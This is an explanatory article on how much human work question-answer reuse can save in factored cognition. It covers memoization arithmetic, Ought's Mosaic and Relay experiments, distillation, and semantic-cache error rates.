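These systems can handle questions that arrive as ordinary text, which the demonstrations at Ought did not attempt. But they lose a guarantee that locked pointers provide, that H's action cannot depend on the hidden data. A model that writes a program from examples has seen the data in them and may treat a coincidence in that data as a rule. In *CPU-ARC*, functions are also looked up by their natural-language descriptions, so choosing which stored step to run requires a judgement about meaning.

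## Calculations of how much human work reuse can remove

In the list example, people take six actions instead of 5,002 because the 5,002 steps involve only six different contexts. The same count works for any question tree. Let N be the number of visits, meaning the number of times a person would have to act if the system stored nothing, and let D be the number of distinct contexts among those visits. Without reuse, H acts N times. With exact reuse, which applies a stored item only to an identical context, she acts D times, once when each context first appears. The share of human work saved is therefore

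`1 − D/N`

For the list, this is 1 − 6/5,002, or 99.9%. The formula also applies to answer reuse if N and D count questions instead of contexts.

This calculation assumes that the table of stored items starts out empty. If earlier trees have filled part of the table, H acts fewer than D times in the new tree, but a fair count has to include the earlier work. Hall and McNamee (1997), in *Improving Software Performance with Automatic Memoization*, timed a program that calculates how easily magnetic sensors can detect a submarine. After ordinary optimisation it took 36 seconds. Memoization during the run reduced this to 2 seconds, and a table saved in advance reduced it to 0.001 seconds. The last figure leaves out the time spent filling the table.

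The formula also treats all calls as equal, although some take much longer than others. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 calls are the same ten-second question, while the other 100 are all different and take five minutes each. Reuse removes 90% of the calls but only 23% of the working time. Quick questions probably recur more often than long ones, so the share of calls saved likely overstates the share of hours saved.

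The computer may save much less work than H does, because action replay can still take it through all N visits.

Programmers have long used the same idea in dynamic programming, which solves each distinct subproblem once and keeps the result in a table. They usually start with the smallest subproblems and have to work out the order in advance. With memoization, they can write the program from the top down and the table fills as subproblems arise, which is why Hall and McNamee regard it as an automatic form of dynamic programming. Memoization suits factored cognition because H sees one question at a time and can't plan the order of the whole tree.

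If subproblems never overlap, as with the binary patterns of Christiano and colleagues, D equals N and neither technique helps. *15.3 Elements of dynamic programming* gives the example of merge sort, which sorts each half of a list separately and then merges the two halves.

### A sentence split in every possible way

Ought considered how a group of workers might find the meaning of a sentence without relying on their own knowledge of the language, so the method would also work for languages none of them knew. In a simple version, H receives a phrase. If it is a single word, she answers directly. Otherwise, she tries every way to cut it into two adjacent parts, asks for the meaning of each part, and combines the results.

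"Old men sing" can be cut in two ways, "old | men sing" and "old men | sing". Each cut leads to a question about one word and a question about two words, and the two-word question leads to two more about single words. Each cut therefore produces four questions, which makes nine including the original. Only six of the nine are different, because the question about each of the three words comes up twice.

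Let Q(n) be the number of questions for a phrase of n words, including the question about the phrase itself. A cut after word k leads to Q(k) questions on the left and Q(n − k) on the right. Over all the cuts, each length from 1 to n − 1 occurs once on the left and once on the right, so

`Q(n) = 1 + 2 × [Q(1) + Q(2) + … + Q(n − 1)]`

The equation for Q(n − 1) is the same except that the sum stops one term earlier. Subtracting it from the equation for Q(n) gives Q(n) − Q(n − 1) = 2 × Q(n − 1), so Q(n) is three times Q(n − 1). Since Q(1) is 1, Q(n) is 3^(n−1).

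The number of distinct phrases grows much more slowly. A sentence of n words contains n phrases of one word, n − 1 of two words, and so on down to one phrase of n words. If no word repeats, all n(n + 1)/2 of these phrases are distinct.

| Words in the sentence | Questions without reuse | Distinct phrases | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 81 | 15 | 81% |
| 10 | 19,683 | 55 | 99.7% |
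| 20 | 1,162,261,467 | 210 | 99.99998% |

The same pattern occurs in the problem of choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The order affects the amount of arithmetic but not the result. To find the order that needs the least arithmetic, a program can try every place to cut the chain, just as H does with a sentence. In *CS 362, Lecture 7*, Saia shows that plain recursion takes exponential time on this problem, although a chain of n matrices has only n(n + 1)/2 distinct subproblems.

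Parsing, or finding the grammatical structure of a sentence, is closer to H's task. *Techniques for Automatic Memoization with Applications to Context-Free Parsing* (Norvig, 1991) presents a simple recursive parser with a 15-line core. With memoization, the parser did the same work as Earley's algorithm, an established method that maintains its own table. The memoized parser's running time grew with the cube of the sentence's length.

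H's work also grows roughly with the cube of n, because the total number of places to cut the phrases does. The 210 phrases have 1,330 such places altogether, and the number H must compare in each call ranges from none for a single word to 19 for the full sentence. If each subquestion and each reply counts as a separate action, she takes 2,870 actions with reuse instead of about 2.3 billion without it, not counting any pointers she has to open.

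If a word repeats, the system uses one answer in both places, which is safe only if that answer covers both uses. In "They robbed the bank on the river bank", whoever is asked "What does 'bank' mean?" has to list both senses and leave the choice to the people who combine the phrases.

Stored phrases also help with later sentences. If someone changes the last word of the 20-word sentence, only the 20 phrases that contain it are new. A change to the tenth word affects 110 phrases. But an unrelated sentence in the same language may share little with the first apart from single words.

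### Why automating 90% of the actions is not enough

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought argued in 2018 that automating 90% of human actions would not make an exponentially large tree manageable. In the sentence example, about 116 million calls would remain. At one minute each, they would take about 970 working years of 2,000 hours, while 210 calls would take three and a half hours. Since each additional word triples the tree, removing 90% of the calls offsets the growth from only about two additional words.

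A system could easily automate about 90% of the questions without much benefit, because most of them are at the bottom of the tree. Two thirds of the questions concern single words, and two ninths concern pairs. If the system had stored the meaning of every word and every pair, it would answer 89% of the questions by itself, but people would still have to answer 129 million. Stuhlmüller concluded that automation has to replace entire subtrees.

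In the sentence example, H asks 2,660 subquestions while working through the 210 phrases, and exact reuse supplies stored answers to 2,451 of them. This hit rate of 92% is barely higher than Stuhlmüller's 90%, but the hits occur at every level. A stored answer for a 15-word phrase replaces a subtree of 4.8 million questions.

With action replay, H's share of the work is just as small, but the computer has to go through the subtrees. At a million visits per second, a 20-word sentence would take about 19 minutes. A 30-word sentence has only 465 distinct phrases for people to work out, but replaying its tree would take more than two years. Action replay alone can therefore leave a tree impractical to run even when it needs little human work.

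Answer reuse also doesn't help enough if the number of distinct questions is itself exponential. Suppose the language has free word order, so that H has to consider every way of dividing the words into two groups, even when the words in a group aren't adjacent. Twenty words form 1,048,575 different groups, and somebody has to work out each group once. Probability calculations can have the same problem. To update a probability distribution, Ought suggested listing every possible outcome, removing those that don't satisfy the condition and rescaling the rest. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 different outcomes.

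For such trees, Stuhlmüller proposed distillation, since a trained model might answer questions that no one has worked through. He added that the amount of training data must not be exponential either. A cache can't meet that condition here, because it needs one human answer for each distinct question.

### Questions that recur by chance

An algorithm's structure determines which subquestions recur. Open-ended questions lack this structure, but a simple probability model can estimate how many of them a person would have to answer.

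Suppose R questions arrive independently, and each has probability p_q of being question q. The chance that q never appears is (1 − p_q)^R, so it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_q)^R. Adding this up over all possible questions gives the expected number of distinct ones, each of which needs a person once:

`expected D = Σ [1 − (1 − p_q)^R]`

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 questions, half are drawn evenly from 100 common ones and half never recur. Each common question has a probability of 0.005 per question asked, so it almost certainly appears at least once. A person must answer each common question once and all of the roughly 5,000 unique questions, which makes about 5,100 human calls, 49% fewer than without reuse.

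The saving would have been smaller earlier on. After 100 questions, people would have answered about 89, a saving of 11%, and after 1,000 the saving would have been 40%. A short trial therefore underestimates a cache's long-run saving. In this example, though, the saving would never go much above 50%, because half the questions are always new.

In practice there is seldom a sharp line between common and unique questions. Cao (1998), in *Infinite Cache, Finite Request Stream*, applied the same reasoning to web pages. If the cache never deletes anything, the chance that it already contains the page for the next request is

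`hit rate after R requests = Σ p_q × [1 − (1 − p_q)^R]`

where q now stands for a page. *The Model*, an earlier part of the same work, assumes a Zipf distribution, in which the second most popular page receives half as many requests as the first, the third a third as many, and so on. The hit rate then grows with the logarithm of the number of requests. With a million pages, each tenfold increase in requests adds about 16 percentage points, as long as there are far fewer requests than pages. Cao notes that earlier measurements of web traffic had also found logarithmic growth. Questions would probably do worse, since a web page has one address and a question can have many wordings.

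The independence assumption doesn't fit question trees well, because subquestions of the same problem often resemble each other and so repeats come in clusters. In the sentence example, all the repetition occurs within one tree.

The effect of a given hit rate also depends on the shape of the tree. Suppose every question leads to b subquestions, and a share h of them have stored answers. The number of questions that people must work on is multiplied by b × (1 − h) from one level to the next. With three subquestions and a hit rate of 49%, the factor is about 1.5 instead of 3, so human work still grows exponentially with depth, but more slowly. It stops growing exponentially only when h reaches 1 − 1/b, which is two thirds for three subquestions and 99% for Ought's imagined worker with 100 assistants. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that broad questions near the top recur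 as often as small ones near the bottom.

### Wording, detail and budgets

Varied wording can remove much of the saving. If people phrase each of the 100 common questions in ten equally likely ways, the cache has to store 1,000 versions, and the saving after 10,000 questions falls from 49% to 40%. With 100 phrasings each, the saving falls to 11%. Matching questions by meaning could recover some of these hits, but it would also introduce false hits.

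Extra detail in the context has a similar effect, even if the wording is perfectly regular. In the sentence example, H might want to know where a phrase comes from, so the question could become "What does 'old men' mean in 'old men sing'?" If every question includes the phrase one level up, the number of distinct questions for a 20-word sentence rises from 210 to 2,661. If every question includes all the phrases above it, up to the whole sentence, no question repeats, so H has to answer all 1.16 billion. The extra text would help her choose between the two senses of "bank", but it would make the calculation impossible.

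A visible budget is a detail of this kind. Ought expected budgets to reduce cache hits substantially and suggested three remedies.

One way to get more reuse is to round budgets to the nearest power of ten before showing them, as Christiano did in some implementations. Budgets between 1 and 1,000,000 then appear as only seven different values, and 6,000 and 20,000 both appear as 10,000. Hall and McNamee used much the same method in their submarine software. Two ways of calculating a position could give results that differed only in the tenth decimal place, so the program standardised the numbers before looking for an exact match. Rounding a budget is riskier because the difference can matter. If H sees 10,000 and gives 4,000 to each of two subquestions, the system can't repeat her action with a real budget of 6,000. She can avoid this problem by assigning shares of the budget instead of amounts.

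Ought also suggested hiding the budget behind a pointer. H could then ask "What is the nearest power of 10 for budget #b?" when she needs to know. The system could reuse the actions she took before asking, whatever the budget, but asking adds work.

The remaining suggestion was to replace exact matching with a more general prediction scheme, which could treat two contexts as similar enough even if their budgets differ. This would allow more reuse, but the scheme would have to predict which differences are unimportant, and it could be wrong.

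All three remedies can conflict with one purpose of a budget, which is to let someone ask a question again with a larger budget and get more thorough work. Ought considered this an important special case of revising a question. If the system ignores the increase, it repeats the actions H took with the smaller budget or returns the answer they led to.

### Short messages

Ought distinguished between low-bandwidth systems, in which questions and answers are a sentence or two long, and high-bandwidth ones, in which workers write in more detail. Short messages raise the hit rate because they contain fewer details that can differ. If each detail in a message has an independent 90% chance of matching an earlier one, a message with 10 details matches 35% of the time, and a message with 20 details matches 12% of the time.

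But with short messages, a problem also has to be divided into more pieces. Suppose a group can solve a problem with ten long questions that never recur, or with 200 short ones. The 200 short questions need a hit rate above 95% to require fewer human calls. If a short question takes a fifth as long to answer, a hit rate above 75% is enough to save time. These calculations leave out the effort of writing subquestions and reading answers, which experiments with people can measure better than a formula.

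Finding a suitable decomposition is harder as well. Ought acknowledged that properly dividing up the task of understanding a sentence is much harder than understanding the sentence. A person who reads an entire paragraph can use connections that nobody has spelled out, but with short messages, some worker has to put each connection into words and pass it on. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists finding a decomposition among the hard problems that people would have to solve before they could use a low-bandwidth system, and adds that the decomposition has to be safe as well as capable.

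Safety is another reason to keep messages short despite these drawbacks. Shorter messages leave less room for text that misleads or manipulates the person reading it, whether or not the system reuses anything. Ought still thought the right length was probably at least slightly longer than in its examples, and wanted experiments with people to inform the choice.

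## Experiments with human participants in Mosaic and Relay

The experiments with Mosaic, Ought's web app for question trees, are evidence of how much work a cache could save. They did not measure savings from reuse, because Mosaic had no automation in 2018.

Ought had meant to add automation before running extensive experiments, but in July 2018 it thought it should already have tried a basic experiment with several people. It planned a trial with about five participants and a human manager to hand out the tasks. Ought hoped to learn how much harder a problem becomes when the workers really are isolated than when one person works through the whole tree and remembers the rest of it.

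Assigning tasks manually was harder than Ought expected. The developer Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler to Mosaic. Sessions with several users began without a cache.

### Seven sessions in Mosaic

Late in 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Every session except the last had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

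The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly across the top-level questions, and had subquestions answered before anyone returned to the question above them. These rules don't stop two people from answering the same subquestion in different workspaces. Each workspace also had a time budget, which participants used up by working there and could partly pass on to subquestions.

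Ought found that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when factored. That is at least 6 to 24 times as long, depending on how one pairs the figures. Reuse alone would have to remove between 83% and 96% of the factored time to match one person. The required reduction may be larger, because Ought doesn't specify whether the hours are elapsed time or the total across all participants. In the second session, the group had five questions, or 1.4 to 2 people per question, so one hour of elapsed time could represent up to two hours of labour.

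With only an hour per session, the participants solved few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, it thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

Some of the difficulty may have come from the time limit, which Ought thought caused frantic activity. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for instance to 400 characters of input and 400 of output per workspace. Text limits would also suit a cache better, because a fixed character limit is the same in every workspace, while the time left can differ between two otherwise identical contexts.

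It is unknown how much of the work in these sessions was repetition. A subquestion about a particular passage can recur only if another top-level question concerns the same passage, so the rate was probably low. Ought published the five trees from the second session, so readers could count the repeats in them, but one hour of work by people new to the method would give a poor estimate for other settings.

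### Oracles

To deal with the long solving times, Ought introduced oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and all the background information. An oracle directly answers a subquestion when people could clearly answer it by splitting it further and the experimenters would learn little from watching them do it. The other participants can then work on subquestions where decomposition might fail.

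Suppose a subquestion would have led to a subtree of 20 workspaces. At 90 seconds each, that is half an hour of work, while an oracle who has read the passage might need one minute. The oracle saves 29 minutes even if nobody has asked the question before, in which case an exact cache would have no answer to return. But if the same subquestion comes up in another tree, somebody has to spend another minute on it, whereas a cache would return the earlier answer without any human work.

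Oracles also make repetition harder to measure. Participants never create the subtree that an oracle replaces, so no one can count the contexts in it. That subtree would probably have contained routine questions, which recur more than others. If so, a hit rate calculated from the rest of the tree would be too low.

It would also be unsafe to store an oracle's answers under the text of the question. An oracle can answer "Why does he refuse the invitation?" because she has read the passage, but the question doesn't include the passage or even the man's name. If someone asked the same question about a different story, the stored answer would be a false hit.

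### Inherited work in Relay

Ben Goldhaber created Relay and ran its experiments for Ought from September to November 2018. Participants took turns working on one problem. Each had ten minutes, then left notes and code for somebody who had not seen them before. Participants could read the whole problem and did not have to split it into subquestions. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that offers mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs, and checks their final answers.

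At the end of the year, Ought counted 98 people who had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems. They spent about 47 hours and solved four of the problems. Goldhaber and Owain Evans later reported 103 volunteers, 48 hours and the same number of solved problems in *Solving math problems by relay*.

The result of four out of 40 makes the method look worse than the evidence warrants, because many problems got little more time than one person would have spent on them. Problems received an average of seven attempts, or 70 minutes of work, and 15 received fewer than five attempts. One of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that Relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced, and note that they made no rigorous comparison.

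Players spent much of their time catching up on earlier work. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing the full ten minutes to read. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Such a test is an obvious thing to store because other number puzzles need it too. Relay let players build on earlier work within a chain, but Ought describes no way to reuse code on a different problem.

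Players also inherited mistakes. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on the problem "Pandigital Step Numbers" for nearly seven hours in total. One line of their program wrongly recorded the first digit of a number as "False", and the error was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure. They say the problem was so large and complex that players struggled to find the bug in ten minutes.

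A wrong cached answer would spread in a similar way. The players had a better chance of catching the bug than most users of a cache would, since they could see and change the code. But the bug affected only one problem, while a wrong cached answer can affect many. Ought mentions that participants introduced other bugs "at times" but gives no number, so we can't calculate an error rate from Relay.

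### Repeated judgments in the later experiments

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers by decomposition, partly because any interesting task required an extremely large tree. It turned to factored evaluation, in which people split up the work of judging someone else's answers. In one version, two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, had read an entire music review, and a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide between them. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which also received two competing answers, and a different judge chose between those.

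The trees grew large anyway. After more than two months, one was still unfinished, and 22 participants had completed or begun 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. That is more than four assignments per subquestion, but it doesn't measure repetition, because each question requires work from a judge and two experts.

Ought's remedy was a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on one path through the tree and concede the rest. If every judge asked six questions and the tree had three levels below the root, the tree would contain 259 questions, but any path from top to bottom would contain only four. Following one path saves far more work than most caches could, but it leaves the other questions unexplored.

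Ought also began to explore the opposite of reuse, giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote, because even skilled participants make avoidable mistakes. Ought (2020) did this on a larger scale in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment with arguments about film reviews in which at least four people judged each step. The 49 largest trees in the analysis had 207 steps in total and received 1,552 judgments, an average of 7.5 per step.

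If a system had stored the first judgment of each step and reused it, people would have made 207 judgments instead of 1,552. This is an 87% reduction under the savings formula, but not a true saving, because Ought collected the extra judgments to avoid relying on one person. The judges disagreed so widely that the accuracy of the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. For these trees, the setting that recognised the most true claims while keeping precision above 80% was the 1st percentile of the judgments on each step, which is close to taking the most sceptical judge's estimate. A cache that keeps only the first judgment can't select the most sceptical one. However, Ought chose this setting after seeing the data, so it may not hold up elsewhere.

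The experiment also doesn't show how often subquestions repeat naturally. Each tree concerned a different review, so a step in one tree was unlikely to recur in another. Ought's 2018 progress reports, October 2019 update and 2020 report give no hit rate or count of repeated subquestions.

At the end of 2018, Ought expected its later experiments to increasingly supplement human work with automation. Ten months later, it still described automating the participants' work as a longer-term aim. It finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

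### Small trials and large trees

In the online discussion of *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, one commenter argues that such trials were never likely to succeed on very hard tasks. The commenter doesn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way "without any additional tricks", and names automated decomposition and the caching of strategies as ways to get larger trees. On this view, the long solving times and the four solved problems are weak evidence against factored cognition in general, because we can infer little from a small trial without a cache about a much larger tree that has one.

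Mosaic's experiments were much smaller than Ought's thought experiment, in which each person has 100 assistants and the number of workers passes a million at the third level. If the participants in Mosaic had spent all 50 hours on 90-second workspaces, they would have completed 2,000. Mosaic had no cache, but such short trials would also have understated the benefit of one.

Stuhlmüller gives a more practical reason for caution. The experiments up to that point were meant to get feedback on the set-up, "not to gather object-level data", and the set-up changed a lot from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining it and scale up.

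One can object that the trials exposed extra work that would multiply in a larger tree. Whenever one person hands work to another, the first has to write down what matters and the second has to understand it. A cache removes this effort only where the same piece of work has occurred before. People still have to find a good way to split each new kind of question, and if they can't, there is nothing worth storing. One problem had plenty of labour, with 41 players, but none of them found the bug in ten minutes.

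Blaming failures on small size also makes factored cognition hard to test. If a lack of workers or caching can explain every failure, no affordable trial could count against it. The commenter acknowledges something similar, saying that Ought's strategy was to try things that would support a case for safety if they worked, rather than things whose failure would show that factored cognition can't work.

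Ought's trials were small, but they are still useful evidence on how long it takes to hand over a piece of work and whether people can find a sensible split at all, since both matter in a tree of any size. The trials provide no data on the share of work that repeats, which depends on how many questions the system has already handled.

### An experiment that would measure the saving

An experimenter would not need a huge tree to measure how often contexts repeat. Participants would answer questions in an app like Mosaic, which would record every context (including which pointers were open), the participant's action and the time it took. At first, whenever a context matched an earlier one, the app would record the match but still show the context to a person instead of replaying the earlier action.

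Suppose the participants work through 1,000 contexts in 25 hours, half the time Ought spent on its Mosaic sessions. If 300 contexts match earlier ones and people spend five hours on those, replay could have saved 30% of the calls and 20% of the time. The experimenter could also compare each person's action with the stored one. If they match in 240 of the 300 cases, the purity assumption held in 80% of cases, and in the other 60 replay would have replaced the second person's action with a different one.

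The participants should work without oracles and under a fixed character limit. Nobody should see the same context twice. The experimenter should exclude people who have learned about the rest of a problem from another workspace, as Ought did in its 2020 experiment when participants reported this. Someone not involved in the decomposition should choose the top-level questions. Some of these questions should be closely related and others not, because the hit rate could differ greatly between the two groups.

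This first stage can't show how replay affects the final answers, because one different action near the top of a tree can lead to an entirely different set of subquestions. To measure that effect, the experimenter would randomly assign the same top-level questions to teams with and without replay, and also give them to individuals working alone. The experimenter would then compare human minutes and the share of correct answers, treating each top-level question as one observation because repeats within a tree are not independent.

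The table of stored actions should start out empty, so that the measured human time includes the time spent filling it. Plotting human time per question against the number of questions already answered would then show whether factored work ever takes as little time per question as one person working alone, and if so, after how many questions.

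## Reuse between questions that are similar but not identical

Exact matching misses "What is 5019 × 50?" when the table contains only "What is 50 × 5019?". A system with approximate matching looks for similar contexts and predicts whether an earlier action or answer fits the new context. When the prediction is too uncertain, the system should abstain and show the context to a person.

In 2018, Stuhlmüller described reusing answers between similar questions as the step after memoization, and a much harder one. The system's predictions of which questions match would have to be well calibrated, so that matches rated 99% certain are right 99% of the time. He also wanted very few false positives, because even a fairly low rate of wrong matches could lead to a cascade of inappropriate actions.

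Wrong matches can cascade because every automatic action creates new contexts that the system also tries to match. Suppose it decides that "How long is #1?" is close enough to "What is the length of list #1?" and repeats H's action, asking "Is #1 empty?". If #1 points to an article about the Nile, this subquestion makes no sense, but it exactly matches a stored context, so the system continues. The first person to notice may be someone who opens the pointer a few steps later and can't see the original question. If each match is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that 100 automatic matches contain no mistake is only 37%. A wrong match can waste all the work below it, whereas an unnecessary abstention adds one human action.

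### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

In a separate project, Predicting Slow Judgments, Ought and collaborators at the Future of Humanity Institute studied whether machine learning could make well-calibrated predictions of what people conclude after long thought, when most of the training data are quick judgments. Approximate reuse poses a similar problem, since a system has to decide whether evidence it already has can replace slow human work.

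The data came from an online experiment called ThinkAgain. Participants read statements about politics and Fermi estimates (rough calculations of unknown quantities) and gave the probability that each was true. They judged each statement several times, with more time to think each round. The team then tried several algorithms, including collaborative filtering, which is used for many film recommendations. It predicts the missing entries in a table of people and items from the known ones.

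The result was weak, and Ought said problems with the dataset made the question hard to explore. Two team members tried to predict the slow judgments by hand from the training data. They found this very hard and did about as well as a simple model. Ought took this as some evidence that the algorithms weren't missing patterns a person would easily notice. The project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, and Ought thought the scientific gain was small for the work involved.

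Because the dataset was unsuitable, the project can't establish that slow judgments are unpredictable, and it provides little evidence about whether approximate reuse can work. Ought also recognised that findings about political statements and Fermi estimates might not apply to the actions people take in a question tree. It decided to postpone further work until it could use data from factored cognition.

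### Distillation as a form of reuse

Distillation lets earlier human work shape the answer to a new question without looking up a stored one. It trains a model on the answers of a tree of workers, and the model then answers new questions from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This form of reuse can extend to questions unlike any single one in the training data.

The drawback is that the model has no separate entry for each answer. If a cache wrongly returns 250,590 for 50 × 5019, someone can find the entry and correct it. In a trained model, the parameters behind the mistake also contribute to many correct answers, so training the model to fix the mistake might change those answers too. A cache also returns no answer when it has no sufficiently similar question stored, whereas a trained model answers every question unless its builders add a way for it to decline.

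If the training data contain only top-level questions and final answers, distillation also loses the intermediate steps, so the model doesn't learn how the tree reached its answers. Unless the training also uses those steps, a tree seems unnecessary for questions that a few experts working normally could answer, since they could produce the same pairs of questions and answers with less effort. The best reason to use a tree is that some questions are too hard for those experts to answer directly.

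*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to reuse reasoning, a handbook that people can read and training. To make the handbook, a language model reviewed its earlier solutions and turned recurring pieces of reasoning into "behaviors", each with a name and a short instruction. With the relevant behaviors in its prompt, the model used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens (the units of text it writes while working) with the same or better accuracy. This figure is a reduction in the length of the reasoning, so it isn't comparable to a hit rate. The researchers also trained models on solutions written with the help of the behaviors. This worked better than ordinary training at turning models that don't reason step by step into ones that do. A person can read the handbook and delete a bad instruction, but can't do the same to the trained model.

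### How a semantic cache decides

Most measurements of approximate reuse come from semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and return them when someone asks a similar question. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, describe the usual procedure:

1. An embedding model turns the new question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The cache finds the stored question with the most similar vector.
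3. It compares the similarity with a threshold, for example 0.95.
4. If the similarity reaches the threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise it calls the language model and stores the new question with its answer.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

`similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)`

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1.

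This procedure can fail when two questions differ by one decisive word. Suppose the cache contains the question "Can my dog have honey?" and the answer that a little is fine for most dogs. Someone then asks "Can my dog have chocolate?" Chocolate is poisonous to dogs. Someone else asks "What's the word on my dog having honey?" *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the two honey questions as an example of a pair with the same meaning whose similarity can fall below a cautious threshold. The chocolate question and the vectors in the table are invented, and real vectors have hundreds of entries or more.

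| Question | Vector | Similarity to the stored question |
|---|---|---|
| Can my dog have honey? (stored) | (3, 4) | 1 |
| Can my dog have chocolate? | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| What's the word on my dog having honey? | (15, 8) | 77/85 = 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the cache returns the answer that a little chocolate is fine, and it calls the model for the honey question, which it could have answered correctly from storage. At 0.90 it uses the stored answer for both questions, and at 0.97 for neither. No threshold accepts the honey question and rejects the chocolate one, because the chocolate question is more similar to the stored question.

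This happens in real data too. In a test with 45,000 classification prompts, Schroeder and colleagues found that correct and incorrect matches had heavily overlapping similarity scores, and the best threshold varied widely between stored entries. Question trees may be especially prone to the problem because workers often ask the same kind of question about different values. Questions with different answers can also differ by only one symbol, as in "What is 50 × 5019?" and "What is 50 + 5019?"

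### The price of a stricter threshold

Schroeder and colleagues measure a cache by two rates, and both use all questions as the denominator:

`hit rate = (correct hits + false hits) / all questions`

`error rate = false hits / all questions`

An error rate of 1% of all questions can therefore be good or bad, depending on the hit rate. If the hit rate is 50%, one hit in 50 is false, but if it is 5%, one hit in five is false.

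In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested fixed thresholds on five streams of questions. The table shows hit rates on three of them: about 51,000 chat prompts, 36,000 classification prompts and 120,000 web searches. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the highest error rate in any run on any of the five streams.

| Threshold | Hits, chat | Hits, classification | Hits, web search | Highest error rate |
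|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 65.6% | 15.9% | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.98 | 51.5% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 32.3% | 14.8% | 8.6% | 2.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halves the highest error rate, but it also halves the hits on chat prompts and removes nearly two thirds of those on web searches. The change has little effect on classification prompts. A threshold's effect on one stream is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

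### Caches with a limit on errors

vCache, the system that Schroeder and colleagues built, lets the operator set a maximum error rate instead of a threshold. Whenever vCache calls the language model, it checks whether the nearest stored answer would have been right. From these comparisons it learns, separately for each stored entry, how the chance of a correct match depends on similarity.

Let p be the estimated chance that the stored answer is right, and x the chance that vCache calls the model anyway. A false hit requires that vCache use the stored answer and that the answer be wrong, so its probability is (1 − x) × (1 − p). To keep this at or below a limit δ, vCache needs

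`x ≥ 1 − δ / (1 − p)`

With an error limit of 1% and a stored answer that is 95% likely to be right, vCache has to call the model 80% of the time. At 98%, it has to call the model half the time, and at 99% or above it can always use the stored answer. In practice, vCache uses a pessimistic estimate of this probability because it has only a few comparisons to estimate it from.

Schroeder and colleagues report vCache's largest gains over fixed thresholds on chat prompts, with up to 12.5 times as many hits and up to 26 times fewer errors. On the classification prompts, vCache was more conservative at error limits below 1.5% and called the model more often.

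Cui and colleagues found a reason for this caution. vCache never uses an entry until it has made at least four comparisons for it. On the three shuffled streams, between 33% and 64% of decisions concerned entries with fewer than four. Their own cache, Surplus, groups paraphrases so that they share evidence. As an audit, it also sends the model a fifth of the questions it would have answered from storage, and it becomes stricter if errors accumulate too fast. The next table compares the two caches with a limit of 1%. The shares of false hits are calculated from the hit and error rates Cui and colleagues report.

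| Stream | vCache: hit rate | vCache: share of hits that are false | Surplus: hit rate | Surplus: share of hits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 16.4% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 2.0% |
| Classification | 17.4% | 2.9% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Web search | 3.5% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 9.6% |

Both caches stay within the error limit, but about one in ten of their hits on web searches is false. The limit applies to errors as a share of all searches, and the caches answer so few searches that many of their hits can be false without the total exceeding the limit.

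Better similarity measures seem to help less than better decisions about when to reuse an answer. *MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but trains a model to split questions into segments and compare those, which gives more hits under the same limit. But when Cui and colleagues tested it on web searches with a limit of 1%, it raised the hit rate only from 3.0% to 3.2%, while Surplus raised it from 2.9% to 6.0% with the same embedding model.

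Whether a cache stays within its error limit also depends on the order in which questions arrive. vCache's guarantee assumes independent questions from a fixed distribution, but the subquestions in a question tree are clustered. Cui and colleagues tested the effect of order with classification prompts sorted by class. A cache that set its threshold on the first 10% of the stream and never changed it had a final error rate of 11% to 13%, against a limit of 1%. vCache did much better, but in at least one run its error rate was 2.9%, against a limit of 2%. Surplus stayed within every limit in the main tests, but its makers ran those tests, and question trees may cluster in other ways.

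### Who decides that an answer is wrong

The reliability of the error rates depends on how equivalence was judged. For chat prompts and web searches, Schroeder and colleagues had a language model decide whether two questions or answers were equivalent. Cui and colleagues found that human reviewers judged web searches more strictly than the model had, so the true share of false hits is probably above one in ten. When Cui and colleagues replaced one judge model with a stricter one on a stream of chat prompts, vCache and Surplus served only 44% to 62% as many hits as before.

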